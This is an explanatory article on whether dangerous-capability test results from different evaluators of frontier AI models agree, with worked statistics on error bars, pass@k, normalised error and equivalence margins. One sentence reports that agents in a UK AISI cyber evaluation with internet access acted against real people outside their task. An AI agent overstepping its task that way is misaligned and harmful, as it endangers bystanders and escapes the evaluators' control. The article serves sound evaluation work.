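# Reproducibility and agreement between evaluators in dangerous capability testing of frontier AI models

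## What a dangerous capability test consists of and who runs one

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The tests are run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and mainly cover cyber attacks, biology and automated AI research. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and what protections it needs. Governments use the results to prepare for what the model will let people do.

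Dangerous capability testing is new. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested models since November 2023. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, describes the science as too new for an outside test to certify a model as safe. Companies and governments now rely on such tests anyway, and often more than one evaluator tests the same model. When results differ, the evaluators may disagree about the model, or they may have run different tests. To tell which, a reader needs to know something about who the evaluators are and how they design a test.

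### Who runs the tests

The developer has the most access to the model. It holds the weights (the numbers that training produces), every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and variants without the safeguards that make a public model refuse harmful requests. It also chooses what to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

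Britain's government institute, UK AISI, depends on developers for access because it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on developers' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. On 1 December, UK AISI nevertheless published results for two new OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the tests, a form of access that the public does not have. UK AISI's US counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Government institutes can bring national security expertise to a test, but they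 withhold some of what they know. For example, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

Independent organisations work under the widest range of terms. Some test only what any customer can buy. At the other extreme, Anthropic began in October 2026 to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of an employee. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Outside readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot retrace the reasoning.

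### One cyber test from start to finish

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the outcome, and the institute's other publications describe most of the set-up.

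An evaluator first needs a particular version of the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators specify the system under test, including its version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. The product name alone is not specific enough. For example, UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it performed markedly better than the earlier one on the same range.

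A test also needs a task. The Last Ones imitates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network with 4 subnets and roughly 20 hosts, which the model can access from the start. No defender watches the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A second evaluator who added an active defender would have a harder test, even if both tests were described as measuring the same ability.

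A language model by itself only produces text, so software around it, called the scaffold, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model to continue. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reused UK AISI's data from the range and describe the protocol behind it as nearly identical to their own. Their experiments used a ReAct-style scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Once the running text passed 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compaction replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. In the cyber runs, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the task but not on partial progress.

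A test also includes the tools given to the agent, which can change even within one institute. UK AISI used to give some agents internet access during cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened that access after agents in one evaluation acted against real people outside their task. Results from before and after the change may therefore come from agents with different tools.

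UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, while some older models had only five attempts at that budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so the institute expected a larger budget to improve the result. Cost is a modest obstacle at this scale. UK AISI puts the cost of one attempt of that length at roughly $85 for two earlier Anthropic models, or about $850 for ten attempts.

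The grader on this range is a program that checks how far the model got along the chain of steps. It leaves little room for opinion, but the evaluator still has to turn ten attempts into a score, and the same ten attempts give three different correct figures. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of the 10, a success rate of 30%. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, or 69%. Because it finished at least once, its pass@10 (the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts) is 100% on this single task.

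From this, UK AISI judged that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. It declined to extend the judgement to well-defended systems, because the range has no defences of that kind. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. The final score alone doesn't show where it failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network on the way, so UK AISI concluded little from the attempt about its skill with industrial equipment.

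The institute now has a harder range than The Last Ones, called Zero Energy, which it reported on in December 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

### The main test formats

Question sets are the simplest format. UK AISI has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. As a baseline for the models' scores, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Another language model usually marks the answers using criteria written by experts, and the institute calibrates it against marks from human experts. Question sets are quick to run, but they measure only knowledge, not whether anyone could put it to use.

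In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system to find a hidden string, the flag. Marking is easy because the model either produces the string or doesn't. UK AISI sorts its challenges into four levels by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded beginner to an expert with more than ten years in the field. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack combines many, which is why ranges such as The Last Ones exist.

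Software tasks often yield a time horizon instead of a percentage. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer. In a simplified form the curve is

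p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls away. At t = h the probability is one half. For an 80% success rate, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so with b = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Two evaluators who each report "the time horizon" of a model can thus be far apart merely because they chose different success rates.

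The figure also depends on the tasks and the token budget. METR put GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for 50% success on its software tasks. UK AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes for 80% success on its cyber tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It keeps the cap deliberately low so that results stay comparable over time. Because the tests differ, the gap between these numbers doesn't measure the gap between the two models. Both sets of tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even under the low cap.

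Studies with human participants come closest to measuring actual harm, since they compare people who have a model with people who do not. In one UK AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the other group did. Such studies are slow and expensive, and evaluators use them sparingly.

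METR's time horizon test and UK AISI's test on The Last Ones differ in nearly every part.

| Part of the test | UK AISI, The Last Ones | METR, time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One simulated network with 32 steps | Over a hundred software tasks |
| Scaffold | A simple ReAct-style scaffold | Chosen for each model after trials on a small practice set |
| Token budget | 100 million per attempt | A token and time limit; METR checks afterwards that the tokens sufficed |
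| Attempts | 10, or 5 for some models | 6 per task |
| Grader | A program that tracks steps completed | Automatic scoring, then human review of runs flagged for cheating |
| Score | Steps completed and full solves | Task length at 50% success |

### Repeatability and reproducibility

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of measurement science, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is the closeness of results when the same people measure the same thing with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and over a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when the place, the people and the equipment change. The vocabulary recommends that reports of reproducibility state what changed and what stayed the same.

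For model tests, repeatability is how closely results match when one evaluator repeats a test under the same conditions. It is far from perfect, because a model can take a different path each time. The ten attempts on The Last Ones had identical settings, and seven of them did not reach the end. METR reported that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Chance affects the results in that last group. The next section covers how much of a gap between two evaluators chance can explain.

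Reproducibility is how closely results match when a different evaluator, with its own staff and equipment, runs the test. A strict reproduction requires the same checkpoint, tasks, scaffold and budget. UK AISI has made this easier by releasing Inspect, its framework for writing and running tests, as open source. Sharing tasks is harder, since UK AISI withholds the dangerous ones and METR also keeps a private set. Evaluators usually use their own tasks instead. Agreement between them is then stronger evidence than a rerun would provide, because the conclusion has held under a different method. Disagreement is hard to explain because the tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

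Reproducibility and agreement between evaluators don't guarantee a correct result. Two institutes that both capped a model at 2.5 million tokens could get the same score and both underestimate what it can do.

### Agreement on the score, the ranking and the verdict

Evaluators can agree on a score, on the ranking of models, or on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger protections. Evaluators who agree on one of these may disagree on the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, are an example.

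The security company Irregular tested both models on its own cyber suites. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a suite about finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Sol's success rate was 14% on the easy challenges and 17% on the hard ones, while Astra's was 63% and 39%. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite. On UK AISI's Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The tasks are too different to expect the two evaluators' scores to match, but Astra ranked above Sol in both evaluations.

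Two evaluators could accept all of these results and still disagree about which capability level a model has reached. OpenAI had placed Sol at the level its policy calls High. A model can reach the next level, Critical, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Based on preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" Critical. Under a policy that required positive proof, Astra could have stayed at High on the same evidence. Irregular's and UK AISI's results are also inconclusive, because the failure on every Elite challenge counts against Critical, while the solved range, which had stronger controls and no planted route, counts towards it.

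The verdict matters most to a decision-maker because it determines which protections a model needs. If the verdict is too low, a dangerous model can be released without those protections, while an overly high verdict keeps a useful model from people who need it, including defenders. The stakes are higher when an outside body must rely on the result. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and Carro and colleagues describe the EU AI Act as the first case of a government mandating evaluations of general-purpose AI. If equally competent evaluators reach different verdicts on the same model, whether a developer has met its duty depends partly on which evaluator it hired. A company close to a threshold would then have a reason to prefer the evaluator with the smaller token budget.

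## Deciding whether two results disagree

Suppose evaluator A reports that a model solved 18 of 40 cyber tasks (45%), while evaluator B reports 24 of 40 (60%) for the same model. Before concluding that A and B disagree, a reader should check whether the two results support the same kind of claim, and then whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. If chance could explain the gap, the reader still can't assume that A and B agree, because two imprecise results will look compatible whether or not the underlying success rates differ.

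### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim that a test can support. A claim of capability under strong elicitation is about the best performance an evaluator can draw out of a model, so the test needs the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A controlled comparison is about which of two models does better, so the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one scaffold for every model or a small set chosen in advance. A claim of safeguard robustness is about whether a model's protections hold, so the test needs the strongest credible attack for the adversary in question.

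OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own scaffold. The distinction is still useful, because a 15-point gap means something different for each kind of claim.

If evaluators A and B are both claiming to show what the model can do under strong elicitation, scores of 45% and 60% don't contradict each other. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a score a lower bound if they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible and the score is still improving. If both scores are lower bounds, A has shown that the model can solve at least 45% of such tasks, and B that it can solve at least 60%. A decision-maker should use B's figure unless chance or cheating inflated it.

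Two controlled comparisons can have very different scores and still agree, because their findings concern the order of the models or the gap between their scores. For example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability. If another evaluator used easier tasks and every model scored higher, that would not contradict the finding, but it would if Kimi K3 scored above the US models.

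Results about safeguards are easy to confuse with results about capability. If evaluator A tested the public version of a model and evaluator B tested a version with its safeguards disabled, A's score may be lower only because the model refused some tasks. Scores can also differ because one evaluator caps the token budget to keep results comparable over time, while another lets the model use as many tokens as it can make use of. A published report doesn't always state which kind of claim it is making, but readers can usually infer this from the set-up. Identical settings for every model suggest that the aim was to compare models, while settings tuned to one model suggest that the aim was to elicit its best performance.

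### The standard error of a success rate

If A and B are making the same kind of claim, the next step is to work out how far apart chance alone could put them. Score each task 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the probability of success. The average outcome is p. An outcome lies (1−p) above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability (1−p), so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

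p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of successes in n tasks has variance np(1−p). Dividing by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = sqrt(p(1−p)/n)

For A, the standard error is sqrt(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so A's 45% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 60%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

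B's standard error is also about 8 points. If the two results are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the difference has a standard error of about 11 points. The 15-point gap is then only 1.4 standard errors, and two identical evaluators would see a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. With 40 tasks each, A and B would need to differ by about 22 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

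Checking whether the error bars overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. If B had reported 70%, its 95% interval would run from 56% to 84% and overlap with A's. But the 25-point gap would be 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time.

The 22 points are a minimum for agents. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial sampling model behind this formula predicts, especially in agentic tests.

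### More attempts are not more tasks

An evaluator who makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks has 200 results, and it is tempting to put n = 200 into the formula. This would cut the standard error to about 3.5 points, which is wrong, because five attempts at one task mostly provide information about that task. With m attempts at each of n tasks, the correct form is

SE² = (V_tasks + V_attempts/m) / n

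where V_tasks is the variance in the true success rate from one task to the next and V_attempts is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only V_attempts.

For example, GPT-5 solved about a third of METR's medium-length tasks on every attempt, a third on no attempts and a third on some. If its success rate on each task in the last group is 50%, V_tasks is 0.167 and V_attempts is 0.083. With 40 tasks, going from one attempt per task to five lowers the standard error from 7.9 percentage points to 6.8, and further attempts cannot lower it below 6.5.

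The pattern was more extreme in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks the models either passed every time or failed every time. An evaluator with budget left should therefore usually add tasks before adding attempts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the same point about the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the data. Redrawing only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty, because it misses differences in how difficult the scenarios are and how the evaluator configured them.

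### Comparing task by task

All this assumes that A and B drew their tasks separately. If they used the same 40 tasks, most of the variation between tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. The reader should then compare the results task by task.

Suppose that both evaluators saw the model solve the same 18 tasks, that B also saw it solve 6 more, and that neither saw it solve the remaining 16. The scores are still 45% and 60%. Only the 6 tasks with different outcomes bear on whether the evaluators differ. If the evaluators were equivalent, each of those tasks would be equally likely to have been solved under A or under B, and the chance that all 6 would be solved under the same evaluator is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Comparing the results task by task also reduces the standard error of the difference from 11 points to 5.6, so the gap now looks real rather than due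 to chance. The evaluators can then look for the cause in those 6 tasks.

If each task has several attempts, the evaluators should average the attempts within each task before taking differences, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses such a bootstrap to compare scaffolds. Each of its 5,000 resamples is a random selection of tasks, with repeats allowed, that keeps all the matched results for a chosen task together.

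None of this is possible from headline scores, so evaluators have to publish or exchange results for each task. Those who withhold dangerous tasks could still exchange pass and fail records, with code names for the tasks. Readers who have only two scores from different tasks also have less statistical guidance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for small AI evaluations, has no recommended interval for unpaired comparisons because they are uncommon in its setting.

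### Variation that error bars over tasks leave out

An error bar over tasks estimates how much the score would vary if the evaluator had drawn different tasks of the same kind and kept everything else the same. It leaves out the variation that would come from using another competent team's scaffold. Each evaluator has usually chosen only one scaffold, so its results can't be used to estimate that variation.

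Error bars that cover only the choice of tasks leave out variation between scaffolds, the software around the model, and this variation can be as large as the error bar. Suppose a model's score varies across reasonable scaffolds with a standard deviation of 8 points. Combined with A's standard error of 8 points from the tasks, this gives a total standard error of sqrt(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. The difference between A and B then has a standard error of about 16 points. Running 4,000 tasks would shrink the task part to less than 1 point but leave the scaffold part at 8. Two very large tests could therefore have tiny error bars that don't overlap, even if they differ only in the scaffold.

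A reader who wants to know whether two evaluators disagree about the model needs to include the variation between scaffolds, since otherwise any difference between scaffolds will look like a disagreement about what the model can do. The reader can leave it out when asking only whether two particular set-ups give different scores. If people or models do the grading, differences between graders add more variation.

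### When the result is "can" or "cannot"

For dangerous abilities, evaluators often care less about the average than about whether the model can do a task at all. They then count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

Suppose two evaluators use identical methods and each make ten attempts at a task that the model solves 10% of the time. Each sees no successes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and at least one with probability 0.65. They reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can do the task if only one of them sees a success, which has probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%. With 30 attempts each, this probability falls to about 8%, and with 50 to about 1%.

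Evaluators A and B appear to disagree mostly because each reduced ten attempts to a yes or no. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but ten failures are only weak evidence that it can't, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. If A saw no successes and B saw one, their combined record is 1 in 20, and neither result is evidence against the other. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of successes and attempts next to any yes or no.

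Pass@5 and pass@10 are different quantities. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has a pass@5 of 41% and a pass@10 of 65%. The formula applies to one task at a time. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate and its pass@10 are both 50%, but putting p = 0.5 into the formula would give 99.9%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Pass@k* that model rankings based on pass@k are often unstable when there are few attempts. They recommend estimating the underlying success rate with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the data and the prior assumptions.

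### Formulas from measurement laboratories

Calibration and testing laboratories also need to know whether their results match, and they have standard formulas for it. In the basic design of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, each laboratory measures the same sample several times under constant conditions. The results divide into two components:

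s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability variance, s_r², measures the spread of results within one laboratory. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², measures how much the laboratories' long-run averages differ. Their sum, s_R², is the reproducibility variance.

Suppose that four institutes each run the same cyber suite five times and get average scores of 40%, 46%, 52% and 58%, and that runs within each institute have a standard deviation of 5 points. The repeatability variance is 25. The variance of the four averages is 60, but 25/5 = 5 of that is run-to-run noise, so the between-laboratory variance is 55. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two, 80, and more than two thirds of it comes from differences between institutes. The reproducibility standard deviation is therefore about 9 points. Two runs in the same institute should usually be within 14 points of each other, and two runs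 in different institutes within 25.

This breakdown measures the size of the problem but doesn't explain it. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (2021) notes that ISO's standard attributes this uncertainty to the laboratory as a whole. For AI tests, that would mix the effects of staff, prompts, scaffolds and budgets. Dangerous capability tests also fit the method poorly, because ISO intends it for standardised procedures that several laboratories already use regularly, with equal numbers of results and a roughly normal distribution. In its standard for testing laboratories against one another, ISO (2015) notes that even with 20 participants the estimated standard deviation can be about 30% off, so two government institutes testing one model can barely estimate it.

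For a comparison of just two results, laboratories use the normalised error:

E_n = (x1 − x2) / sqrt(U1² + U2²)

Here x1 and x2 are the results, and U1 and U2 are their expanded uncertainties, usually two standard errors each. An E_n between −1 and 1 is a pass. In ISO's version, one result comes from a reference laboratory whose value is the standard. AI testing has no such laboratory, so a value outside the range shows only that A and B differ, not which of them is wrong. When A and B use separate tasks, the absolute value of E_n is 15 / sqrt(15.7² + 15.5²), or 0.68, which is a pass.

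The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. Galliana and Lanzillotti (2015), in *Extensive Comparison between INRIM and a Secondary Calibration Laboratory*, had to correct for this, because both laboratories relied on standards that INRIM, Italy's metrology institute, had calibrated. They subtracted a correlation term from the variance of the difference:

u²(d) = u1² + u2² − 2r·u1·u2

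where u1 and u2 are the standard errors and r is the correlation between the errors. The correction was small in their case, but it can be large for AI evaluators who share tasks. In the example with 18 tasks solved by both, r is about 0.74. The corrected E_n is 1.33, a fail, where the uncorrected formula gave a comfortable pass with the same scores.

When evaluators share a scaffold, a defect in it lowers both scores and leaves the difference small, so any such formula can also miss the error. ISO similarly warns that a faulty method in general use can bias a value set by consensus, and that the value's stated uncertainty won't reflect that bias.

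### Showing that two results agree

A pass on E_n, or a difference that isn't statistically significant, is weak evidence of agreement. The less data an evaluator collects, the larger its uncertainty and the easier it is to pass. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, applied newer criteria to recent laboratory comparisons and found that some results that pass the E_n test are inconclusive. The comparison of A and B with separate tasks is also inconclusive, because the 95% interval for their difference runs from −7 to +37 points. The data fit both perfect agreement and a gap of 37 points.

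To show agreement, the evaluators need an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would make no practical difference to the decision at hand. They conclude that they agree only if the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the possible outcomes look like this:

| 95% interval for B minus A | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4 to +6 | The results agree to within the margin |
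| −7 to +37 (separate tasks, as above) | Undecided: the data fit both agreement and a large gap |
| +4 to +26 (shared tasks, as above) | The results differ, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| +12 to +30 | The results disagree by more than the margin |

This requires evidence of agreement, so two results no longer count as agreeing just because a small test was too imprecise to detect a difference. It also requires more tasks. To establish agreement within 10 points on separate tasks, with success rates near 50%, A and B would need about 190 tasks each, even if their scores were identical. If they used the same tasks and got different outcomes on only 15% of them, about 60 would be enough.

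The evaluators must set the margin before they see the results, or they could widen it until they agreed. They should base it on the decision the results will inform. A margin of 10 points may be harmless far from a capability threshold but too wide near one, where scores of 24% and 26% can lead to opposite verdicts. If the verdict is what matters, each evaluator should report the probability that the model is above the threshold. For a threshold of 50%, if we first assume that every success rate is equally likely, A's 18 successes in 40 give a probability of about 27% that the true rate is above it, and B's 24 successes give about 89%.

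### What HiBayES adds

HiBayES is UK AISI's open-source software for analysing test results with hierarchical Bayesian models. Instead of averaging attempts into tasks and tasks into a score, it fits one model to all the raw results. A simplified version for comparing evaluators would be

log(p / (1−p)) = overall level + evaluator + scaffold + task

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and the last three terms are adjustments that the software estimates from the data. The left-hand side converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, so that the adjustments can be added together. The output is a range of plausible values for each term, which lets a reader ask directly how large the evaluator term is.

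The method relies on partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each task or evaluator towards the average across all of them, more strongly where data are scarce. This limits the influence of one lucky result on a rarely tried task. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for groups with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. For tasks that a model either always or never solves, as in GAIA, they use a variant that gives each task its own success rate.

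A hierarchical model also shows when two results differ only because of how they were averaged. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, because most are reasoning items, while weighting the two domains equally gives about 66%. Two evaluators with identical results in each domain could therefore publish overall scores 12 points apart. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise warns that averaging can hide how a model does in particular domains, and recommends looking at both overall and domain-level results.

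The evidence for hierarchical statistical models is good, though the benefit is mostly in the error bars. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the nesting of the data can produce spurious differences between AI models. In AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, compared a related class of statistical models with simpler methods. When well specified, the statistical models gave similar estimates of accuracy and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but they required more assumptions.

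If A always uses one scaffold and B always uses another, no software can separate the evaluator's effect from the scaffold's, so at least one of them has to run both scaffolds. The equivalence rule that Luettgau and colleagues suggest for HiBayES is also too generous. It treats two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. An evaluator who ran five tasks and saw two successes would have an interval from about 12% to 78%, which contains both A's interval and B's, so the rule would call that result equivalent to both. Five tasks are too few to establish equivalence, and evaluators who use HiBayES should apply a margin to the difference between results instead.

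### What optstop adds

HiBayES analyses results after the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AISI tool for deciding during the test whether to continue. It recalculates the credible interval as results arrive and stops the test once the interval is narrower than a target set by the evaluator. A target width of 0.05 means the estimate is precise to within 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies one target to repeated attempts at a task and another to the whole group of tasks. It also stops the test if the interval is still wider than the target but is no longer shrinking noticeably.

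Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because a run of failures looks like a precise estimate of zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the optstop tool multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the target, so that it collects more data. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators can first try the tool on finished results, or run the full test and have the tool record when it would have stopped.

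Pilditch tried the second approach in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repeats. Stopping early with optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. To check for bias, Pilditch matched the full and shortened results item by item and set an equivalence margin of 2 points. Across all nine settings, the estimated effect of stopping early was 0.03 points, with a 97% interval from −0.2 to +0.3, which is inside the margin. Three of the settings were undecided on their own. Two of these used pass or fail scoring, and both met a wider margin of 5 points, so a finding of agreement can depend heavily on the margin.

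Evaluators who want to compare results can agree on how precisely to measure a score instead of how many attempts to run. If each measures the score to within 2.5 points and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores is precise to within about 3.5 points. They can then conclude that their results agree to within 5 points if the scores are no more than 1.5 points apart.

However, the stated precision is somewhat optimistic. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Evaluators who used such intervals would find disagreement too easily with E_n and agreement too easily with an equivalence test. The nine settings used public question and writing benchmarks rather than the long agent runs where savings would matter most. Optstop also changes how many attempts an evaluator makes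 but not how long each attempt may run, so two evaluators can both reach their precision target and still get different scores because one cut every attempt short.

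## What US and UK government tests of the same models found

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 shortly before their release. They published their results side by side, so readers can compare the two governments' findings. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published a single set of results.

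US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation but mostly used different tasks. Calculating an agreement rate would require many tests that both institutes ran, and the 2024 exercise had almost none.

### The 2024 tests side by side

The Sonnet figures below come from US AISI and UK AISI's technical report on that model, and the o1 figures from US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Cyber scores are pass@10, and the other percentages are averages over attempts. The scores in brackets are from the best reference model, which is the best of the public models that the institute ran for comparison.

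| Domain | Institute | Tasks | Attempts per task | Message limit | Sonnet (best reference) | o1 (best reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US AISI | Cybench, 40 challenges | 10 | 100 | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber, non-expert level | UK AISI | 29 of its 47 challenges | 10 | Unpublished | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber, apprentice level | UK AISI | 13 or 14 of its 47 challenges | 10 | Unpublished | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
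| AI development | US AISI | MLAgentBench, 9 tasks for Sonnet and 8 for o1 | 5 for Sonnet, 10 for o1 | 60 for Sonnet, 100 for o1 | 57% (46%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 6 task families for Sonnet, 7 for o1 | Usually 10 | Unpublished | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine learning | UK AISI | 2 task families | 10 | Unpublished | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 6 task families for Sonnet, 8 for o1 | 10, or 3 for some | Unpublished | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
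| Biology | US AISI | LAB-Bench, 1,166 questions in 5 sets | Varied | Unpublished | Below human experts on 3 sets | Below human experts on 4 sets |
| Biology | UK AISI | Findings withheld | – | – | – | – |

Cybench is a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. UK AISI's 47 challenges include 15 public ones and 32 private ones written by its own and outside experts. The experts also rated the challenges' difficulty. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years' experience in security.

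The software tests differ even more. In MLAgentBench, the agent must improve a machine learning model, and the score runs from 0% for the starting version to 100% for the best human result. UK AISI's software tasks include building a small web service and repairing faulty servers. UK AISI published none of its biology findings on either model, so the biology results can't be compared.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The summary of the Sonnet report lists a score of 48% on MLAgentBench for the best reference model, but the results for each task average 46%. The o1 report describes nine MLAgentBench tasks but lists results for eight, and its averages match those eight results.

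### Why the institutes ranked o1 differently on cyber

US AISI and UK AISI ranked o1 and the new Sonnet in opposite orders. US AISI found o1 10 points ahead of the new Sonnet on Cybench, while UK AISI found it 11 points behind at the non-expert level. The new Sonnet was the best reference model in both comparisons, tied with OpenAI's o1-preview on Cybench.

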